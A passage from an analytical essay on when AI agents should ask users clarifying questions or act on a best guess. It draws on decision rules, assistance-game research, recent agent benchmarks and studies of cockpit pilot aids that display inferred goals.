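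The simple rule also assumes that the only alternative to asking is acting on the best guess, when a compromise may be available. Suppose archiving is worth 10 if she wanted an archive and 8 if she wanted deletion, since she can still delete the files later. Archiving then has an expected value of 8.4, far better than deleting, even though she probably wants the files deleted. With archiving as an option, an answer from her improves the expected result by only 1.6 instead of 8. The agent should still ask if asking lowers the value of the result by 1, but not if it lowers it by 2.

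Some questions reduce uncertainty without improving the result. For example, asking whether the folder dates from 2023 or 2024 doesn't help if the agent would archive it either way. To value a question, the agent has to work out what it would believe after each possible answer and find the best action under that belief. It then averages the results over the possible answers, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the total with the expected result of acting now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who built a procedure of this kind for language-model agents, also count the information a user provides by correcting an action afterwards.

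### Why the cockpit aids rarely needed to ask

The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate do not describe calculating the value of a question, but the rule may explain why their software changed displays without asking. The pilot could usually correct a wrong page with a glance and a button press, so L was small. A question would have been more of a burden, because the pilot would have had to read it and respond, perhaps under fire, before seeing the useful display. If c is greater than L, the software should never ask under this rule, however uncertain it is, because (1 − p) × L can't be greater than L.

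In an article on human-computer etiquette in Communications of the ACM, one of the designers of the helicopter's display software recalls that pilots in two-person cockpits spent as much as a third of their time coordinating their intents and plans. This supports the idea that answering a further question would have been a significant burden on the crew. It also suggests that even trained people who share a mission find it worth a lot of effort to make their intentions clear.

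The interpretation works less well for actions a crew could not undo. A false report of an enemy sighting may mislead other people before anyone corrects it, so L could be large. That is a good reason to offer the option of copilot approval.

### How the associate scored display changes

The software did not ask before changing a display, but it did account for some of the drawbacks of a change. It scored each possible arrangement on the stability of the display as well as on workload and missing information. It also stored pilots' preferences, such as where they wanted pop-up windows, which a designer had entered before the mission.

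According to Funk and Miller, putting information where a pilot did not expect it was "poor form". Such an arrangement lost points, but the software could still choose it if the gains were large enough. They compare this to bursting into a meeting with a customer, which is rude unless the building is on fire. For example, the window for accepting a new route normally appeared in the lower right of the map, but the software could move it to keep important targets in that corner visible.

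The reward that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use in their version of the assistance game has a similar form:

R = G(s, θ) − C

G is how well the final state s serves the user's goal θ. C is the burden the interaction puts on her, including reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action, and she can set how much each of these counts. In both designs, a large enough benefit can justify bothering the user.

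The associate and an assistance game treat uncertainty about the goal very differently. As Miller describes it, the associate first decided which tasks were active and then scored ways of supporting them. The score did not include the chance that the tasks were wrong, and asking the crew was not among the options it compared. An assistance game averages the reward over all the goals the person might have, which makes it possible to put a value on asking a question.

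The associate's score did include one harm that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do not list, the disruption from an unexpected change that turns out to be right. A designer could add this disruption to the simple rule as u. If asking first removes the surprise, then asking is better when (1 − p) × L + u > c. If the woman can easily restore her files, a u of just 0.5 would make it better to ask.

### When the machine is wrong about the person

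The rule depends on an accurate value of p. Suppose the agent puts the probability that the woman wants deletion at 98%, when the evidence supports only 80%. Its estimate is just above the 97.5% threshold for permanent deletion, so it deletes the files without asking. It calculates an expected value of 9.2, but the true expected value is 2. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error, and because the agent is overconfident, it doesn't ask the question that might have exposed it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that a designer may not have a trustworthy prior or reliable estimates of how users with different goals express themselves.

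One source of such errors is a user model that assumes people always act optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this assumption in a simulated navigation task, where a person demonstrated a route and the machine inferred which places she valued. They varied how close to optimal the machine assumed the demonstration to be. The machine learned nothing from the route when it assumed random behaviour. It also had trouble when it assumed perfection, because many different goals have the same optimal route. It did best with an assumption between these extremes.

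Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general reply. Their method works even if the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as her chance of choosing each action depends on how much reward it would lead to, given how the machine plans to respond. One common model of this type, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always, with a parameter β setting how reliably they do so. This is more realistic than assuming perfect rationality, but someone still has to choose β. The model also doesn't cover every kind of mistake, since a slip in typing a folder's name may have little to do with how much the user values either folder.

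A wrong prior does the most harm when the person cannot correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

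Suppose she wants the shape with both blocks at the side, so she puts hers there. A robot that assumes people simply work towards their goals learns only a little from this, because someone who wanted the other shape would have made the same move half the time. If the robot gave her shape a probability of b before the move, it now gives it 2b / (1 + b). When b is 0.2, that is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top wouldn't have helped, because that fits only the other shape. Whenever b is below one third, she can't get the shape she wants, however rational the robot assumes she is.

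In Lazarski and Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the person also chooses her move to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by starting on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants both at the side. It becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior. They call this robot corrigible because the person can always redirect it. They prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally. The computation is quick because its time grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player.

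This result depends on strong assumptions. Each goal must have an action that identifies it alone, and using that action as a signal must not leave the person worse off. Both players must know the prior and be perfectly rational. When the prior strongly favours the wrong shape, the person may gain only a tiny advantage from the informative move, and the robot becomes certain only if it assumes that she never overlooks this advantage. Lazarski and Fisac checked their method only on the block-building example, and left games in which one action fits several goals for later work.

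They also respond to an earlier worry that such a robot depends too much on whether the person is trying to teach it. They argue that even if the robot's model is inaccurate, it responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives her more control. That is a good answer if she chooses her moves carefully, but suppose she wants one block at the side and one on top, and places the first at the side without thinking about the robot. The robot that looks for signals would confidently build the wrong shape, while one that didn't, with an 80% prior for the shape she wants, would finish it correctly.

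An AI agent could make the same mistake with a hurried user. It might reason that she would have typed "delete" if she had meant it, when she had typed the first words that came to mind. Unlike the players in the block game, the agent could avoid this mistake by asking her what she meant.

### The difficulty of exact solutions

Even with a perfect model of the person, solving an assistance game exactly is usually too hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem considerably by turning the two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation. They could do this because θ is the only thing the players do not both know.

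In the simplified problem, each step involves choosing an action for the machine and a rule for what the person would do under every possible goal. If the person has |Aᴴ| actions, the machine has |Aᴿ| and there are |Θ| goals, the number of options is |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|. Malik and colleagues use a cooking game in which each player can add bread, meat, tomato or nothing. Two possible recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step, and ten would give more than four million.

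Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this work. Each of the machine's plans specifies how it would respond to each thing the person might do, so a planner evaluating that plan can work out the person's best action for each goal directly, without going through every possible rule. The planner then has to compare only the machine's four actions at each step. This made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

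The reduction in planning is large, but Lazarski and Fisac still consider the remaining planning too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that existing solvers can't handle goals in ordinary language. Designers therefore have to approximate, for example by looking only one question ahead, as the simple rule does. This can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one, but it is probably good enough for an agent deciding whether to check something before it deletes a folder.

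A full solution would also include a strategy for the person, and the machine's strategy is optimal only if she follows hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person, but suggest that the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

### People who change their minds

The original definition makes θ static, so the person wants the same thing throughout the game. Funk and Miller describe a driver who decides halfway through a trip to stop for milk. Her navigation aid tells her to turn right, and she cannot tell whether the instruction accounts for the milk. In an assistance game, the belief update could make this worse. If the odds start even and ten observations each favour "drive home" over "go to the shop" by two to one, the odds become 1,024 to 1. After she changes her mind, the machine would need ten equally strong observations in the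 other direction to return to even odds.

Designers can reduce this problem with a model that allows for changes in the hidden goal over time, as Grace's hidden Markov model did with a pilot's manoeuvres. Suppose the machine is built to assume a 5% chance at every step that the driver has switched goals. The probability it assigns to her driving home then levels off at about 95%, and three observations that point to the shop are enough to make the shop more likely.

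This works for errands, where the assistant should obviously serve the latest goal. It is less helpful when the assistant has influenced what the person wants. If a user comes to prefer short summaries because her assistant has stopped showing her longer ones, a model with a changing θ can detect the new preference, but it can't determine whether the assistant should serve that preference or her earlier one.

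## Do current AI agents ask when they should?

An agent needs some idea of what the user might want in order to choose between asking and acting. Engineers could describe nearly every task of an attack helicopter's crew before takeoff, but nobody can describe everything a person might ask of an AI agent. A user who types "Clear out the old project folder" may want the files deleted, archived, or moved to a colleague's drive, or may want everything deleted except the contracts.

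### Writing the list of goals during the conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), uses a language model to write a new list of possible goals, in ordinary text, for each conversation. In their question-answering experiments, the model proposed five goals at a time. The model then scores how well each goal fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR uses the scores as weights instead of the exact probabilities that Bayes' theorem would give. After each user message, the model can keep, drop or add goals.

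The weights are the model's own rating of each goal. The researchers didn't use the probabilities that language models assign to text, which might seem more principled, because typos and sentence length can change those probabilities even when the meaning stays the same.

To value a question, REVOIR simulates how the user might answer it. It picks a goal from the list, favoring those with higher weights, and prompts the model to answer the question as a user with that goal would. The model also estimates how well each possible action would serve the user. REVOIR then applies the ask-or-act rule to these estimates, so the designer or user only has to set the penalty for asking a question.

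A short list can leave out the user's real goal. If the woman wants the files moved to a colleague's drive and the model has not proposed that goal, no simulated user will give that answer, and REVOIR may undervalue the question that would have revealed it. But REVOIR can add the goal as soon as she mentions it, whereas the helicopter's engineers would have had to write a new template.

### What happened when REVOIR decided

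Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation of a household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the prompt included examples of users and their preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for those users and 56.0% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained further to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The 56.0% figure is the fairer comparison because REVOIR had not seen those users in its prompt.

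REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six points. Better timing can hardly explain this, because the other agent received far more answers. REVOIR probably chose better questions or made better use of the answers, so its lead over the fine-tuned model doesn't measure timing alone. Even at its best, REVOIR left more than 40% of preferences unsatisfied.

A second set of tests used questions with several possible readings. It compared REVOIR with two methods that ask clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty about the goal, whether or not this would improve the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, those methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a version where the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. According to the theory,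 an assistant should behave this way when mistakes are easy to fix.

Ordinary reasoning agents did worse at this. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it responds. Above the "low" setting, it sought very few clarifications, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the question. This is plausible, although they infer it from the results. If the pattern extends to agents that act on files and accounts, those agents may rarely ask for clarification on the jobs people care most about, since people are likely to choose a high-effort setting for them.

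### Asking the user or looking it up

An agent may know exactly what the woman wants but not which of two folders her team has stopped using. It could tell from the dates on the files, so asking her would waste her time. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called PROUR that separates doubt about the user's goal from doubt about the world.

At each step, PROUR has a language model propose five interpretations of the user's goal. For each interpretation, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each possible next action. It then splits the total doubt about the next action into two parts:

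H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the set of action probabilities under interpretation k, and p̄ is their average across all interpretations. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is and is zero when one action is certain. The part in brackets is high when different interpretations lead to different actions, so the missing information has to come from the user. The other part is high when the agent would be unsure what to do even if it knew the goal. PROUR then looks for the missing fact with tools that cannot change anything.

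If three of the five interpretations clearly call for deleting the folder and two for archiving it, the total entropy is about 0.67, all of it doubt about the goal. If all five call for archiving, but each leaves the agent split 60–40 between two folders, the total is again about 0.67, but all of it is doubt about the world. PROUR's thresholds were 0.25 for doubt about the goal and 0.20 for doubt about the world. In the first case, it would ask the woman whether she wants the files deleted. In the second, it would check for itself which folder is the old one.

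PROUR measures doubt about the next action, so it ignores differences between goals that would not change that action. But it uses the same thresholds whether the files would be easy or impossible to restore. REVOIR can account for that difference because it estimates the value of each outcome.

Li and colleagues also analysed 19,022 steps in which an agent faced some uncertainty, taken from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model labelled the steps, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. In 89.1% of the steps the missing information was about the world, such as a reservation number or a refund rule, and in 10.9% only the user could supply it. In 645 steps the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

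These proportions probably differ for other kinds of work. A shop's database contains nearly everything an agent needs except what the customer wants, while someone who wants help with a wedding speech has most of the relevant information in their head.

The agent with PROUR completed 28.17% of the τ-bench tasks, averaged over the two businesses, compared with 17.40% for the same agent without it and 23.60% for the best earlier method the researchers tested. These scores are low partly because the models were small. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and a still smaller model that the researchers had trained wrote the questions. When the agent ran on the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the score from 37.12% to 48.20%.

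Asking and looking things up both seem to have helped. A version that could only question the user scored 25.15%, and one that could only look things up scored 22.85%. The lookup-only version did well on the airline tasks, but it scored 15.7% on the shop's tasks, slightly below the agent with no help. The full method needs a lot of computation, since each decision can take 30 calls to a language model.

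The cockpit aids also had sources to consult before they interrupted the pilot, such as the helicopter's sensors. CAMA, the German transport assistant, checked the mission objectives before it issued a warning. An AI agent should likewise look up what it can before asking. In the folder case, it could check the dates, find out whether a backup exists and see what happened to earlier projects. If there is a backup, the agent might not need to ask, because a mistake would do much less harm.

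When the goal is unclear, though, PROUR asks the user first, because the goal may determine which facts matter. In Li and colleagues' example, a passenger wants a "later" flight, and the agent has to find out what "later" means before it can choose one. But the agent can sometimes learn the goal from records too. If all of the woman's finished projects are in an archive, a quick look there would make archiving the likely answer. Looking first is probably better when it is quick and changes nothing.

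### Asking the model how complete the request is

Having the model rate the request itself takes fewer resources. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) told models to score, at every step, their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seemed, from 0 to 1. If the second score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. He tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests.

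The separate score worked better than a single confidence score. With a single score, it is hard to tell whether an agent is unsure because many products look alike or because the user never mentioned a colour. Matsnev measured success with F1, which combines the share of an agent's clarifying questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it caught. His method raised average F1 on the household tasks by 73% over the simplest alternative.

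The absolute scores are less impressive. Average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and about 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Since half the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked for clarification every time would score 0.67. On the household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's clarifying questions were warranted, but it asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests. On the shopping tasks, it asked about roughly 11% of them.

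Matsnev also found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks he used, including three from which he had removed no details. This result concerns the model's confidence in its actions, so it doesn't directly show that the model misjudges what users want. It is still a reason to be cautious about REVOIR's weights, which also come from a model's estimates.

Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the two scores. On one of the unaltered sets, which used simulated websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev read some of the failures and found agents that had spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Telling a model to look for gaps in every request can therefore lower task success even when the model never interrupts the user.

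### Frontier agents with missing instructions

More capable agents also differ a great deal in how often they ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI removed details from complete tasks in three benchmarks to make 285 underspecified versions. The tasks covered coding, office work and the use of online tools. The researchers tested five models from late 2025, each with a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

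| Model | Online tools | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking usually helped. On the online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without questions and 78% with them, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It had solved all of the original tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks that it and two other models could do. They had also chosen half of the altered versions because agents consistently failed them without the missing detail. So the fall to 47% doesn't measure how much vague requests hurt performance in ordinary use. The partial recovery to 78% is more informative.

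GPT-5.2 gained most from questions on the coding tasks, solving 91% instead of 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly asked about code and solved 79% either way. But GPT-5.2 also asked many questions it didn't need to. On the online-tool tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail for themselves in 20 of the 100 versions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts overall, so it must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at those 20.

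Agents ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to help, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The model asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Its progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user's help and by 16.7 points with the busy user's, so it got about two thirds of the benefit from fewer than half as many questions. A sentence in the instructions is a crude way to tell an agent how much a question would burden the user, but it seems to work.

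Whether a detail is vague or missing altogether may also matter. In a smaller comparison using Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues observed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. "The old project folder" is a similar phrase, since it sounds specific enough to act on. Agents could more easily notice the gap when the detail was removed completely.

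Extra questions can also do harm. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 underspecified coding tasks and reports that additional questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information that offset whatever the agent learned. Prompting alone may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

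An agent working on a long task also has to decide when to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing detail at different points during a task, whether or not they had asked for it. Agents with an unclear goal solved 40% of the online-tool tasks without help. They solved 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 50% if they learned it at three tenths and 44% at the halfway point. After that, learning the goal made no real difference. Information about which file or data source to use lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could partly find it out by exploring.

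The same researchers let three models decide when to ask in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. That looks late for a question about the goal, although the timing results are clearest for a different set of tasks.

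Pu and colleagues found much higher rates for the same three models on office tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and their set-ups may have differed in other ways. An asking rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and a developer could probably change it substantially without changing the model. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies, so the figures are better evidence of how widely agents can differ than of how often the latest ones ask.

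### Simulated users are easier to work with

In all of these experiments, software played the user, and sometimes it was a very helpful one. When an agent in Matsnev's tests asked about an incomplete request, the program revealed the whole original instruction. The simulated user in Gulati and colleagues' office sessions supplied the missing detail whenever an agent used the question tool. These designs can show whether an agent noticed a gap, but not whether a person would have answered its question usefully. The woman with the folder might answer only half of a long question, or reply the next morning.

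In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

The simulators tended to give complete information early and were more polite than people. With GPT-4o as the customer, only 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. A person might open with "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for the rest. Simulators may therefore hide the problem that clarifying questions are supposed to solve. The human participants were paid to play a role, so real customers could be even harder to help. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend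 to coding and other kinds of work.

Participants often judged the agent's success differently from τ-bench, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. PROUR's 28.17% comes from the same benchmark, so it measures how often the database ended up as expected, which may be quite different from how often customers would have been satisfied.

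Simulated users can also respond too favourably to incomplete work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a case in which a user wants a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user responded about as warmly to an agent that supplied only prompts for making the images as to one that supplied image files. This matters for any system that relies on users to correct its mistakes. Human annotators agreed with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is reassuring about the simulated user's judgement, but it doesn't show that busy people would bother to send a correction.

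User simulators also represent some groups less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that they are particularly poor at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that the disparity grows with age. A developer who tuned an agent's questions on simulated users could make the agent worse for some groups without noticing.

Tests with simulated users probably overstate the value of asking questions, because simulated users answer readily and lose nothing when interrupted. In the household tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. They kept it low because the methods they were comparing against did not account for such a penalty. At that level, a question is worth asking if it raises the expected share of satisfied preferences by a twentieth of a percentage point.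 Few people would want to answer a question for so small a gain, but finding out what gain they would accept requires tests with real users.

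## Should an assistant show the user what it thinks they want?

An assistant can spare users a question by displaying its guess about their goal and carrying on unless they correct it. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did this with four small buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. The buttons showed the inferred mission context and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. A pilot who disagreed with an inferred task could press a button to override it and enter a different one.

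The developers considered this new for an associate system and particularly wanted to know what pilots would think of it. Miller and Dorneich explain that it let a pilot in flight tell the associate, in effect, that he did not mean to attack yet and that it should stop helping him do so.

In the 1998 simulation, pilots rated the usefulness of each button from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use". Miller reports averages of 4.4 for the mission context, 4.3 each for the pilot's and copilot's tasks, and 4.0 for the associate's task. The overall average was 4.25, although some pilots complained that they had too little training with the buttons.

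These scores are high, but it isn't clear why pilots rated the buttons so highly. The developers called the buttons a "Crew Coordination and Task Awareness" display, and each pilot could use them to see what his colleague was supposed to be doing. Pilots may have valued that more than the chance to check the software's inference. It is even less clear whether the buttons made pilots more willing to accept the associate, because no trial compared the associate with and without the buttons.

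### Why perfect inference might not be enough

In 2001, Funk and Miller used the buttons to support a broader argument, that even an aid that always inferred a pilot's intent correctly might not be good enough. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. An aid that adapts purely by recognising plans gives the user its help without showing the goal it has inferred.
2. People change their goals, and the aid may or may not have picked up the latest change.
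3. The same help can fit both the old goal and the new one, so the user can't always tell from the help whether the aid has kept up.
4. A good record doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show that the aid has understood this particular change.
5. People in dangerous situations won't fully trust help that they can't check.

Some designers of the earlier Pilot's Associate conclude that the user needs to see the inferred goal, be able to correct it, and see the aid accept the correction. They admit that they had made the Pilot's Associate somewhat too autonomous.

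The third and fourth premises seem right to me as a matter of logic, and the example of the driver who decides to stop for milk shows why.

Suppose a driver's navigation aid is right about her destination 98% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time in the first few minutes after she changes her mind (both numbers are invented). She knows she has just changed her mind, so 70% is the figure that matters to her. If the routes to her house and to the shop both begin with a right turn, she can't tell from an instruction to turn right which destination the aid has inferred.

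The fifth premise is weaker. Funk and Miller support it with research on airline crews, which they say has shown that a "strong but silent" partner causes problems. But a silent copilot also withholds his doubts, and software may have none. People can also come to trust a silent aid through experience. A driver whose navigation aid has detected every change of plan for a year may stop caring whether it shows her the destination. The argument is therefore most convincing for new users and for situations where a single failure could have very serious consequences.

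Funk and Miller describe a trade-off between adaptiveness, workload and unpredictability. They infer from it that a system for complex situations probably can't both save work and be perfectly predictable. Showing the inferred goal is a compromise, since the pilot reads a little more but is less surprised when a page changes.

### What the display costs

The obvious objection to showing pilots their inferred intent is that helicopter crews already had too much information to absorb, and this adds four more lines of text. When the inference is right, as one hopes it usually is, a pilot who reads them gains only reassurance. Correcting a wrong inference takes still more attention, perhaps under fire. Miller and Dorneich themselves report Miller's view that automation cannot save work without some loss of control.

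The ask-or-act rule can be extended to weigh this cost. Let q be the chance that the user notices a wrong goal on the display and corrects it in time, and let d be the cost of having the display to read. If a correction costs nothing extra, showing the goal is better than acting silently when

q × (1 − p) × L > d

As before, p is the probability that the best guess is right and L is the loss from a wrong action. The table uses the earlier example of the woman's project folder, where p is 80%. We assume that she catches half of the wrong guesses and that d is 0.1.

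| Situation | Act silently | Show the goal and act | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is permanent | 2 | 5.9 | 9 |
| She can easily restore the files | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Deletion is permanent and the job is urgent | 2 | 5.9 | 0 |

With these numbers, showing the user the inferred goal is the best choice when a mistake would do little harm or the job can't wait. Asking is much better when the agent is about to destroy something and has time to wait for an answer.

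How much the display helps depends on how often the user reads it. If she can restore the files, the display is worthwhile only if she catches at least one in six wrong guesses. After reading fifty correct guesses in a row, she may well stop reading them, and the display will then protect her very little.

Designers can make display changes less disruptive without hiding the inference. Miller and Dorneich suggest announcing a change before it happens, marking a recent one, or letting the user return quickly to the previous display. They recommend these partly because switching the whole system off is a crude way to correct it.

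### Letting pilots state their goals

A designer can also avoid some of the guesswork by having the user state the goal. Researchers at Oregon State University tried this in the 1990s with the AgendaManager, an experimental aid for airline pilots. They had reviewed 324 accident reports and found that in 76 of them the crew had mismanaged tasks, for example by starting one late or attending to the wrong one.

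Pilots must repeat an air traffic controller's instructions back. Oregon State University's *The AgendaManager* (1997) describes a cockpit aid that used a speech recogniser to process these replies, so it could detect that a pilot intended to descend to 9,000 feet without requiring him to say anything extra. The aid listed his goals on a screen, together with any problems in achieving them.

Suppose the pilot then set the autopilot to 8,000 feet by mistake. An aid that inferred goals only from actions might treat 8,000 feet as his goal. The AgendaManager already had his stated goal, so it could show an amber message about the conflict. Using a stated goal avoids much of the difficulty CAMA had in telling a pilot's error from a change of plan.

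In *An Agent-Based Cockpit Task Management System*, Funk (1997) reports a test in which he and Woo Chang Cha combined goals that pilots stated with goals that software inferred. Ten general aviation pilots flew a simulated trip from Eugene to Portland with and without the goal recogniser, and the analysis used data from eight of them. The recogniser inferred goals by comparing pilots' actions, such as moving the throttle, with scripts of what pilots do to achieve each goal. If no script explained an action, the software alerted the pilot, who could correct the action or state the goal aloud.

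The researchers estimated, with 95% confidence, that the system recognised at least 87% of spoken goals on the first attempt, at least 99% of inferred goals, and at least 93% of goals overall. The speech recogniser was a 1990s product, which helps explain why it did worse than inference, and a second attempt raised its accuracy to 99%. The inference task was also very easy. Cha and Funk attribute the near-perfect result largely to their simple scenarios and scripts, and the software could use goals the pilot had already spoken as clues.

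They also concluded that the method added no workload, but the data don't really establish that. Average workload was higher with the recogniser in all three phases of the flight. During takeoff and climb it was 3.8 with the recogniser and 3.0 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. With only eight pilots, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

*The AgendaManager* (Funk and Braune, 1999) then tested the full aid against a conventional system for alerting crews to faults. The researchers used the first two of ten airline pilots to fix problems with the set-up. The other eight each flew a 30-minute scenario with each system. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equivalent.

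| Measure | AgendaManager | Conventional system | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 seconds | 53.6 seconds | 0.082 |
| Correct priority between flying and managing systems | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Time with every task going satisfactorily | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |
| Pilots' rating, from −5 to +5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.0006 |

Funk and Braune call the first result statistically significant in their text, although it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The results overall still favour the AgendaManager, and unlike those of the helicopter study, they include measures of what pilots did as well as what they thought. Pilots corrected faults in almost exactly the same time with either system, which suggests that the AgendaManager's advantage came from managing tasks and goals.

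The speech recogniser failed on 5% to 10% of the goals, and an experimenter entered those by hand. The results therefore show how useful the AgendaManager was when it had nearly all the pilot's goals, including some it would have missed in a real cockpit. It also ranked tasks and monitored their progress, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of giving it the goals.

The researchers made the aid passive so that pilots wouldn't have to manage a complicated exchange with it. When a flying task was going well, the line for that task on the screen was grey and had no comment, so as not to distract the pilot.

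### Shared plans in current agents

A person who types a request to an AI agent has already stated a goal, but usually less precisely than a pilot would. "Clear out the old project folder," unlike "descend to 9,000 feet," has several meanings. An agent can reply with its more specific interpretation, such as "I'll move the 2023 folder to the archive and delete the duplicates." This lets the user catch a misunderstanding, much as a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch one. Many agents also present an editable plan, then mark off the steps as they work.

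*Magentic-UI* (2025) calls this co-planning and describes it as a way to move the work of interaction to the start of a task. The paper offers several hypotheses about the benefits. A few minutes spent on the plan will save more time later, and co-planning might also resolve ambiguities, draw on the user's planning skill, and let her watch the agent less closely while it works.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Microsoft with 24 people who used an agent to build spreadsheets. Each person tried two versions of the agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One acted on requests immediately, and the other had a Plan Mode that asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan.

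The plan had at most seven steps of one sentence each, and users could edit, add, remove or reorder them. In one example, a woman asks for a household budget, deletes a category for debt payments, and requests a chart. She then runs the plan as far as step 4 to check whether it is going in the right direction. The system marks each step as pending, in progress or done as it works.

Plan Mode also handled unanswered questions sensibly. The researchers instructed the agent to make an assumption and show it in the plan instead of asking again. The user could answer the questions she cared about and quickly check the agent's assumptions about the rest.

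Participants preferred Plan Mode for creativity support and collaboration, and they spent less effort refining the result, but the final spreadsheets were not notably different. Planning may have moved work to the start of the task, where users had to answer questions and review the plan, so total effort may not have fallen. Similarly, people in the helicopter study clearly liked the system, but evidence of better results was hard to find.

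As with the four buttons, it is hard to tell which feature people liked, because the study compared all of Plan Mode (clarifying questions, an editable plan and progress updates) with an agent that had none of these features. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compared features more narrowly. Participants used two planning tools with similar interfaces, but one also let them give feedback on a specific part of the plan and make larger changes to its structure, which was the main difference. A similar study could compare Plan Mode with and without the visible plan.

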